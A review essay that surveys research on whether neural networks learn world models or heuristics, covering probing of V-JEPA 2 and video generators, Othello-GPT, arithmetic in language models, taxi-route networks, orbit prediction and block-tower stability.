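Performance on both physical tasks fell while image classification barely changed, so both tasks seem to depend on the local heads. But the interventions affected the two tasks differently. Blocking nearby time steps reduced judgments of impossibility to chance and left direction of motion mostly readable, while the combined block did more damage to direction. Some interventions were also drastic. The encoder divides a clip into eight time steps, so when everything within three steps is blocked, a patch in the fourth step can draw only on the eighth.

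Finally, Joseph and colleagues tried to steer the direction of motion. They altered the activations so that their probes would read 90° for every video, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Before steering, its readings missed the target by 82.9° on average. Steering with one to five probes still left an error of more than 50°, but steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9°. In many language models, by contrast, changing a single axis can be enough to control a behaviour.

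### Do these results favour heuristics?

Joseph and colleagues conclude that their findings support heuristic accounts of intuitive physics over a physics engine. This goes further than their evidence allows, mainly because they studied V-JEPA 2's encoder and not the part that predicts forward. Encoding a video is more like producing the list of blocks that Battaglia and colleagues' program started from than like simulating how those blocks move. The same encoder could feed a predictor that simulates or one that relies on heuristics.

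New predictors trained on the activations of each layer gave the best results on impossible events when they used the middle layers. Even those trained on the first layer did well, although linear probes on that layer performed near chance. So a predictor can make good predictions from information that a linear probe fails to extract.

The unrelated axes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Detecting that a cube has turned into a cone doesn't require knowing which way it is moving. Even when direction matters, a simulator could detect an impossible event by comparing the scene it predicted with the scene that appeared, and the size of the mismatch is a different quantity from the direction of motion. Battaglia and colleagues' program used a single run to compute both how many blocks fell and where they went, but there is no reason to expect it to store those two answers in the same place.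 The probes were also trained on very different videos, one set showing a lone ball from above and the other showing objects that pass behind screens.

A simulator doesn't have to store its variables compactly either. It could spread direction of motion over a hundred dimensions, provided that it updated all of them correctly. Nor does it have to derive acceleration from velocity. A simulator running forward does the reverse, using acceleration to update velocity:

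vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt

An encoder that has the video in front of it can estimate acceleration directly from three successive positions:

aₜ ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt²

Studies of other networks differ on some of these points. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that video generators compute physical properties across the whole video but store them locally, around the objects. That is closer to what Joseph and colleagues expected of a physics engine. In *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), linear probes could read position very well from a small world model called LeWorldModel (R² of about 0.94 to 0.98) but could not read velocity at all. The model's training target was a single frame, which contains no velocity. How a network stores motion therefore depends partly on what it is trained to predict.

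The results count against one version of the simulator account, in which a network learns a short list of variables like the one a programmer would write. They give little support to the heuristics account, because it makes no clear prediction about how many dimensions a network would use to store a rule, such as the rule that objects don't vanish.

### Stronger probes give different answers

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probing result can depend on the probe. The study used three kinds: a linear probe, a small neural network, and a "temporal attentive" probe that receives the patches and time steps separately and can compare them. One of the tests was Minimal Video Pairs, in which two similar videos have opposite answers. A probe scores only if it gets both right, so random guessing would score 25%.

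On the largest V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 networks, the linear probes scored 43–48%, the small neural networks 72–88% and the temporal probes about 93–95%. Someone who tried only linear probes would have concluded that these networks contain little information about physical plausibility.

The type of probe also changed the ranking of the networks. A scene in IntPhys 2 counted as correct only if both possible videos scored above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The original VideoMAE had the lowest score of all six networks with a linear probe (31.4%) and the highest with a temporal probe (73.9%). The test had only 51 scenes, so small differences mean little, but the difference between VideoMAE's two scores is large.

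A flexible probe might learn the task by itself. To test this, Punzo and colleagues retrained the temporal probes with scrambled labels, and V-JEPA's score on the video pairs fell from 95% to 10%. (A probe that gives both videos in a pair the same answer scores zero, so scores can fall below 25%.) The probe therefore needs a real connection between activations and labels. It could still be computing part of the answer itself, for example by reading an object's position at two moments and detecting a jump. Training the same probe on an untrained network would help show how much the video network contributes.

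When the researchers replaced each video with one repeated frame, scores fell sharply on both tests, so a still picture is not enough. Shuffling the frames also lowered scores on the video pairs. But on IntPhys 2, the linear and temporal probes for V-JEPA 2.1 did exactly as well with shuffled frames as with ordered ones. A simulator needs to know what came first, but these two probes could have reached their IntPhys 2 scores with a cue that doesn't depend on order, such as the ball being missing from too many frames.

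These findings also weaken the comparison of axes by Joseph and colleagues, which relied on linear probes. If two tasks share information in a form that linear probes cannot detect, their axes could look unrelated. This is less of a problem for IntPhys, where linear probes did well, than it would be for the video pairs.

### Plausibility inside video generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, which, unlike V-JEPA and VideoMAE, are mainly video generators. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a video remains. They work on a compressed encoding of the video, which a separate network produces and later turns back into pictures.

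A generator normally makes its own videos, so the researchers needed a way to find out what its activations would be for an existing one. They ran the process in reverse. If v is the change that the generator would make to a partly noisy video Z at time t, a step back towards noise is

Zₜ₋Δₜ = Zₜ − Δt · v(Zₜ, t)

They took 100 such steps for each video and trained linear probes on the activations during these steps. For WAN, the probes averaged 81.27% accuracy over IntPhys and InfLevel at judging whether single videos were possible, compared with 71.36% for the best V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE encoder tested. Probes on the compressed encoding performed at chance. On IntPhys 2, however, every network scored only about 55–68%.

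So a probe can read plausibility from the generator's activations but not from the encoding the generator takes as input. The encoding must contain the information in some form, since the video can be reconstructed from it, including the moment when a ball vanishes. The generator makes that information easier to read, although it was never trained to judge plausibility.

The probes could also estimate numerical quantities. In videos of a ball flying in an arc, they estimated the ball's starting position almost perfectly in all three generators. For its starting velocity, R² was at least 0.99 in CogVideoX and LTX-Video but 0.88 in WAN, the network whose activations were best for judging plausibility. With only three networks, this is only a hint, but it fits the suspicion that detecting an impossible event doesn't require a precise record of motion.

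These same generators can still produce videos that break physical laws, perhaps because they have the information but fail to use it. Esmati and colleagues tested which parts of the networks matter by adding noise to one block of layers at a time and generating a video. In WAN, plausibility was most readable in block 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. This is partly expected because damage to an early block spreads through all the later ones. The researchers also scored the damaged videos with their own plausibility probe, so any bias in the probe affects the scores.

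*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) provides more practical evidence that generators leave some of this information unused. It describes a small component that reads plausibility from a generator's middle layers and uses it to guide generation. This made the videos more plausible without retraining the generator. If the generator already made full use of that information, the component should have made little difference.

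### Why readable does not mean used

A probe can find a quantity that nothing later in the network depends on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in networks that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the patches that contained the objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another picture did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count, so a failed probe does not prove that the network isn't using the information.

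A different approach is to remove the information a probe has found and see whether the network does worse at its task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers who did this in 2021 found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much that property matters to the task.

Steering experiments can give a misleading impression of use if a probe measures their success. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, took the weights w of a plausibility probe in a small VideoMAE, added them to the activations at strength α, and found that the probe's judgment flipped. But this follows from the formula for a linear probe:

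w · (h + αw/‖w‖) = w · h + α‖w‖

Adding w must raise the score, whether or not the network uses plausibility. Alam also reports that the effect disappeared when the change was made after the sixth layer, and takes this as evidence that physics is located in that layer and earlier ones. But the probe read the sixth layer, so a later change could not have affected its score. Joseph and colleagues' steering test was better because the probe used to check the result was trained on different videos, but it still showed only that steering changed what a probe reads.

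In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) examined the forward prediction that Joseph and colleagues had left out. They made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. A network whose surprise depends on physics should be more surprised by the continued fall when there is a platform and by the stop when there is a gap, because those outcomes are physically impossible.

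V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the ball that stopped in both settings. The two outcomes in each setting shared the same opening frames, so the predictor made a single forecast for both. With a solid platform in view, that forecast was on average closer to a ball falling through the platform than to one coming to rest on it. In this broken-cue test, the network's error depended on the type of motion instead of whether the motion was possible. The result agrees with V-JEPA's earlier weakness on solid objects, but the 98% on IntPhys is harder to explain as a bias toward one type of motion, because an outcome that is possible in one of its scenes is impossible in another.

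Hristov and colleagues also found that linear probes on the V-JEPA 2 encoder could classify events in IntPhys 2 as possible or impossible with about 58% accuracy. That is not much above chance, and it comes from different videos, so it doesn't show that the encoder contains information about the platform that the predictor fails to use. The encoder may have had little such information to pass on.

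A direct test would combine the two approaches by changing the direction of a ball's motion in V-JEPA 2's encoder, as Joseph and colleagues did, and then running the original predictor instead of another probe. If the predictor uses the encoded direction, its forecast should match the one for a real video of a ball moving the new way. A wall in the ball's new path would make the test harder, because a simulator should then predict a bounce that was not in the original video.

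## Rules and shortcuts inside sequence models

Nobody can write down every rule behind an ordinary video, so it is hard to say what a network that had learned them all would contain. Board games, arithmetic and street maps are easier to study because researchers know all the rules and can check a network's internal state against the true one. Most research in these areas uses sequence models, which are networks that learn to predict the next item in a series, such as the next move in a game.

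### A board rebuilt from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. It received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the squares formed a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A copy trained without the games that began with one particular move, out of four possible openings, still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the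 time, so the network had not simply memorized games.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best small neural network probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the same kind of probe read an untrained network. Linear probes always misclassified at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board if they are trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to read colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum can compute that either-or condition.

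Othello-GPT also uses this information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered its activations until the probe read one square differently, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. By this standard, its predictions contained 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing result by training seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

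### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Finding a usable board state inside the network does not show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes an attempt to find out. One rule the researchers found is roughly that if a disc lands on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This is wrong whenever B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many such rules, each tied to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it had also learned one compact algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes similar rules, which apply when a line of "mine" discs in some direction ends at a "yours" disc.

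The researchers also looked at how the network gets from the board to a legal move. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the eight layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence for heuristics, because the complete list of patterns is the rule of the game written out for each square. One reader of the post argued that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once.

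Another reader pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board, applying each move in turn, takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. A layer also can't start from the finished board that it computed one move earlier. So although Othello-GPT has a world model, it does not seem to simulate the game by updating one board from move to move. Local rules that are usually right may be close to the best that a network with this architecture can do.

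### How language models subtract

A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" might work through the digits as children do at school, or it might have memorized the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, used a method between these two. Single neurons responded to patterns in the numbers and raised the scores of matching answers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165, and a third those of answers ending in 8, only 158 gets a higher score from all three, although no single neuron has computed it.

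The researchers switched neurons off to see which ones mattered. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to answer correctly, and 91% of these fitted a simple pattern. When the researchers switched off every neuron for one pattern, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, but other patterns still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

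Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as fitting a pattern if the overlap was above 60%, and they could only test for patterns they had thought of. Llama 3 also reads any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, which makes it harder to apply school methods, which work digit by digit. All four models had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to newer models that write out their working.

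Researchers have since proposed several other mechanisms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions. It also describes a proposal that models place numbers on a helix and add them as if they were angles on a clock. If each unit is worth 36°, then 6 + 8 becomes

216° + 288° = 504° = 360° + 144°

and 144° stands for 4, the last digit of 14. This is a real algorithm, since it works for any two numbers. But a network that used it would also need something to turn the angle into an answer, and a neuron that favours answers ending in 4 could do that job. Some of the rival accounts may therefore describe different stages of one mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified explanation an open problem.

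Behavioural evidence gives some support to the heuristics account. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition can do badly when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits, or can treat A + B differently from B + A. A general procedure for addition should not depend on the order of the numbers.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's position with 91% accuracy.

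However, legal moves can be easy to produce. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

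They then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Turns replaced | Valid rides, trained on shortest routes | Valid rides, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined that network's activations and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. The researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the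 trials.

The network's mistakes came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong one can dominate and make an illegal turn look legal. This was most likely when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the map-drawing test.

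These findings also change what the stricter test seems to measure. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented the taxi's position correctly at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%, which leaves many detour failures unexplained.

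The original conclusion holds up better for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in a network of this kind, though it encoded the direction of the destination. That direction and some common turns may be enough for ordinary trips, but they help little after a detour into unfamiliar streets.

### Reversing the roles of symbols

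Training data had a similar effect in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, a network trained on championship games produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on random games. But there were also far more random games (20 million, against about 112,000 championship games), and about 30 times as many random taxi rides as shortest routes. These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount.

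In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the two separately. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle with two rules, ABA and ABB. Given "cat dog cat, sun map", the model should answer "sun", because the example repeats its first word. Given "cat dog dog, sun map", it should answer "map".

The researchers gave some words a fixed role during training to offer the models a shortcut. At full bias, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A model could skip the comparison between words and learn something like "if the third word is on the first list, repeat the fourth word; otherwise repeat the fifth". In the test, the two lists swapped roles while the rules stayed the same. This is a broken cue, which should not affect a model that compares words.

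Every model did almost perfectly on puzzles like those in training. When the roles were reversed, models with a vocabulary of 100 words and full bias failed, while models with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias. One likely reason is that the shortcut requires learning which list each word is on, which takes a hundred times as much memory for 10,000 words as for 100. Checking whether two words match takes about the same machinery for any vocabulary.

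Li and Webb also tested whether the models represent the rule separately from the words. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA puzzles (e_A) and many ABB puzzles (e_B), then changed the activations z for a new ABA puzzle to

z − e_A + e_B

The flip rate is the share of puzzles where this changes the answer to the one the other rule would give. Except in the bias experiment, the researchers took these figures when models first reached 95% accuracy, but the figures for the smallest training sets come from models that never learned to solve new puzzles.

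| What varied in training | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Words with a fixed role | near 0% if all | 98% if none |
| Size of vocabulary | 5% with 100 words | close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |

The vocabulary result best separates the effects of variety and amount of training data, because these models all trained on two million puzzles. The comparison of rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules also used longer patterns.

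Models with small vocabularies eventually changed their method. With 50 words, a 12-layer model solved the puzzles early with a flip rate of 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. The change was not visible in its accuracy. A much smaller two-layer model took longer to solve the puzzles, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

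The design of the network mattered less. A plain network with no attention heads to pass information between words also reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 words, though it took about twice as many training steps to solve the task. Variety also had an effect in a second task, in which models had to remember which attribute belonged to which person. The experiments are good evidence that variety in training can itself produce a reusable mechanism, although the models were small, the tasks were artificial, and a mechanism that compares symbols is a general rule rather than a simulator.

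### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

If long lists discourage shortcuts, one might hope that a learner which prefers simple solutions will find the intended rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that this preference is not enough by itself. They consider a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If that rule takes L bits to write down and fits n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

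error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error rate below about 0.7%, with 99% confidence. This bound applies only to new examples from the same source, and it applies to a shortcut of that length as much as to the intended rule.

Suppose a learner must accept only strings that consist of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and its training data contains every string of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits all the data and may well be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the blocks, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

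Yang and colleagues tested the argument on nested arithmetic problems that keep only the last digit of each result. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1 to get 7. One model learned to reason step by step with all its earlier working in view. A recursive model with the same design, trained on the same problems, solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer.

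With enough training data, both were nearly perfect on new sums of the usual length. The researchers then tested them on sums whose full working was longer than the training limit of 595 tokens (the units of text the models read).

| Length of working, as a multiple of the limit | Step-by-step model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
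| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The step-by-step model did about as well as guessing one digit out of ten. The recursive model could still solve longer sums because they mostly contain more subproblems of a familiar size. Its accuracy fell on the longest sums, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

The researchers planted shortcuts in training data to test whether they could cause such failures. In one training set, an intermediate result deep in the working always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link, the step-by-step model still copied the intermediate result 93% of the time and was right only 7% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87% of the time. Across six planted shortcuts, the step-by-step model scored at most 15% and the recursive model at least 86%.

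This comparison favours the recursive model because the researchers hid the planted shortcuts from it. They decided in advance where each subproblem began and ended, so their method requires someone to know which information is relevant. The model could still use a shortcut inside a subproblem. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fit its training data almost perfectly with the wrong rule even when its design could represent the right one.

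Yang and colleagues also prove that some of these failures must occur on familiar subproblems. Suppose the step-by-step model has found a rule shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the current subproblem. If it gave the same answers when it saw each subproblem alone, its rule would be one of those rules, so it could not be shorter than all of them. The model must therefore get at least one subproblem right within the full working and wrong by itself.

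### Local rules that use a map

The random-walk taxi network combines a usable state with local rules. It keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position, which makes it more like a simulator than Othello-GPT is. But the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues describe choose one turn at a time, favouring turns that are legal at the current intersection and point towards the destination. When the researchers removed the network's sense of direction, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. These mechanisms don't require the network to work out the rest of the route before it turns.

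Local rules also seem to have shaped the map. In the training run the researchers followed, a smaller random-walk network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. In the full-sized network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. Vafa and colleagues had also found this kind of grouping in a 2025 study of other sequence models. The grouping makes the network more robust, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal and it has a chance to recover its position.

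Training data therefore has to vary in the ways that will matter later. Random walks took the taxi through many more combinations of turns than shortest routes did, which probably explains why forced detours hurt performance so much less. But the rides began only about nine moves from their destinations, so the network got little training in tracking its position on long trips. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on positions late in a ride and far from the destination. If their explanation is right, this should reduce illegal turns on long trips, whether or not it improves the map.

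## Asking trained models a new question about a familiar system

The taxi network had to keep track of its position because the legal turns depended on it, so that result doesn't show whether a network can use what it has learned for anything besides its original task. Asking a new question about the same system is more informative, because a network that simulates the system should not need a separate rule for each question.

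### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can make Kepler's predictions has also learned something like Newton's law.

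They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each was a list of positions recorded every week or every six months, and the network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet,

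F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant.

The first test gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. The network's estimates for the other points were poor. The comparison was a simple method that uses the true masses, positions and velocities to find the two most similar points with known forces, then averages those forces. This method did well without using the law of gravity, so the network needed only the right variables to do well, not the formula.

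The second test used 10,000 solar systems. The researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's estimates. They got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five leave out distance altogether. The comparison method's estimates gave the correct law every time.

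Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five were random samples from one set of test systems, and the same fine-tuned network produced all the estimates. Probably no short formula fitted the estimates, so the search found a different accidental match each time. The differences between the formulas still count against a single stored law of gravity, but they are not evidence of five separate heuristics.

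The comparison was also slightly unfair. A planet's mass cancels out of its own motion, because its acceleration is

a = F/m₁ = Gm₂/r²

A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow the same orbit while the sun pulls on them with very different forces. The comparison method was given the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the orbit. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the solar-system test, they also removed the effect of the planet's mass by scaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, but the network still did badly.

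They then trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The positions of such pairs do reveal their masses, because the lighter body moves in a wider path around their common centre. The formula that fitted this network's estimates was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In this formula the force at least falls with distance, but it doesn't depend on the second mass.

The researchers also ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models in mid-2025. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them. Someone who recognizes the inverse-square law needs only one known force to calculate the rest. In one system, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), where r², the squared distance from the sun, is about 728. Multiplying the two gives 0.0212, so the force anywhere else on the orbit is 0.0212/r². Most of the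 models' estimates were poor, but the test covered only five systems and the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

### Same state, same answer

A network might have trouble specifically with forces, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it examines a network's answers, not its activations. A learner with only a few examples must guess how they extend to other cases, and its guesses show which cases it treats as alike.

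The simplest version involves a marker on a line of five positions. If the marker starts at position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both take it to position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They then look at the labels it gives to other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. They calculate two measures:

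respecting state = P(same answer | same state)
distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always answered 1 would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The researchers rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from each step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Training on Othello did not raise the transformer's scores, which were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with no such training. The orbit network also did badly on a version of the test for continuous quantities.

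However, Othello training helped a great deal when the new questions were more natural.

| New question about the board | Transformer without Othello training | With Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So the network learned something reusable from the game. Random labels may be a harsher test because they can differ between two nearly identical boards, whereas an error on one or two squares may barely change a count of discs. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the resulting board still had the right legal moves. The network seems to have kept roughly as much information about the board as its original task required.

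### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning changes the network that researchers are trying to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this caused the poor result in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the network before any fine-tuning. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own estimates had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier for a linear probe to read.

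Speed and distance from the sun also became harder to read from the network after fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut encouraged by narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. Their explanation fits the test on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues describe using suns of many different masses in their second test, so narrow data cannot be the whole explanation. The probe's force readings were also off by about 25% on average, and the formula that fitted them had a 1/r² term plus a leftover term. The network's information about force was therefore approximate, and the network may not use that information even though a probe can read it.

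Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was before. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions poorly. Linear probes on these networks could barely estimate the energy of the gas (a correlation of about 0.2 at best), but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the networks to estimate it. A score after fine-tuning therefore reflects both the information a network already had and what it gained or lost during fine-tuning. An untrained network given the same fine-tuning is a useful comparison.

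### A network that has to compute the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the original training instead. The orbit network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that symbols 3,500 and 3,501 stand for adjacent places. They found that the published network's internal map of positions was still distorted after training (a linear probe had an R² of 0.86), which would make distances hard to calculate. They trained new networks on ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors.

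With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used symbols. The information a linear probe could read from them depended on how many past positions they received.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With two, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton would have done, and use it to find the next position, which is a form of simulation.

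The network with two positions has little choice, though. If the time steps are short, the next position is

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt²

and the two known positions supply everything except the acceleration, a. All the suns in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. If the suns had different masses, two positions would not be enough, because it takes a third to show how sharply the path bends. The researchers got Newtonian behaviour by building in something they already knew about the problem.

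The networks that received more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favour a network that simulates by computing forces. Liu and colleagues expect such a network to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this or ask their networks a new question.

### From moving a block to judging a tower

Block towers allow a test in which both questions depend on a single quantity. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, used pictures of two to four cubes in a neat stack, except that the top one was off-centre. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text, either whether the tower was stable or how far to move the top block to make it as stable as possible. If the blocks have width w and the top one is off-centre by x, the answers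 are

best move = −x
stable if |x| < w/2

A model that can work out the best move already has x, and only needs to compare it with half a block's width. In other pictures, the misplaced block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model had to move it sideways, or sideways and up.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each task on 10,000 pictures, using one of two methods. In imitation training, they showed the model the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model gave 16 answers to each picture, and training strengthened the ones that earned above-average rewards. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to transfer better, because children seem to learn about objects by handling them.

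| What the model learned to do | Accuracy on stability, reinforcement learning | Accuracy on stability, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Move the top block sideways | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Move a block on the floor sideways | 50.3% | 59.6% |
| Move a block on the floor sideways and up | 74% of valid answers | 50.6% |

In the last row, more than half of the answers after reinforcement learning were invalid. Both methods taught the model to move the top block almost perfectly, but it judged stability far less accurately than a model trained on that task. These figures overstate the transfer, because the model was already above chance on stability before any of this training.

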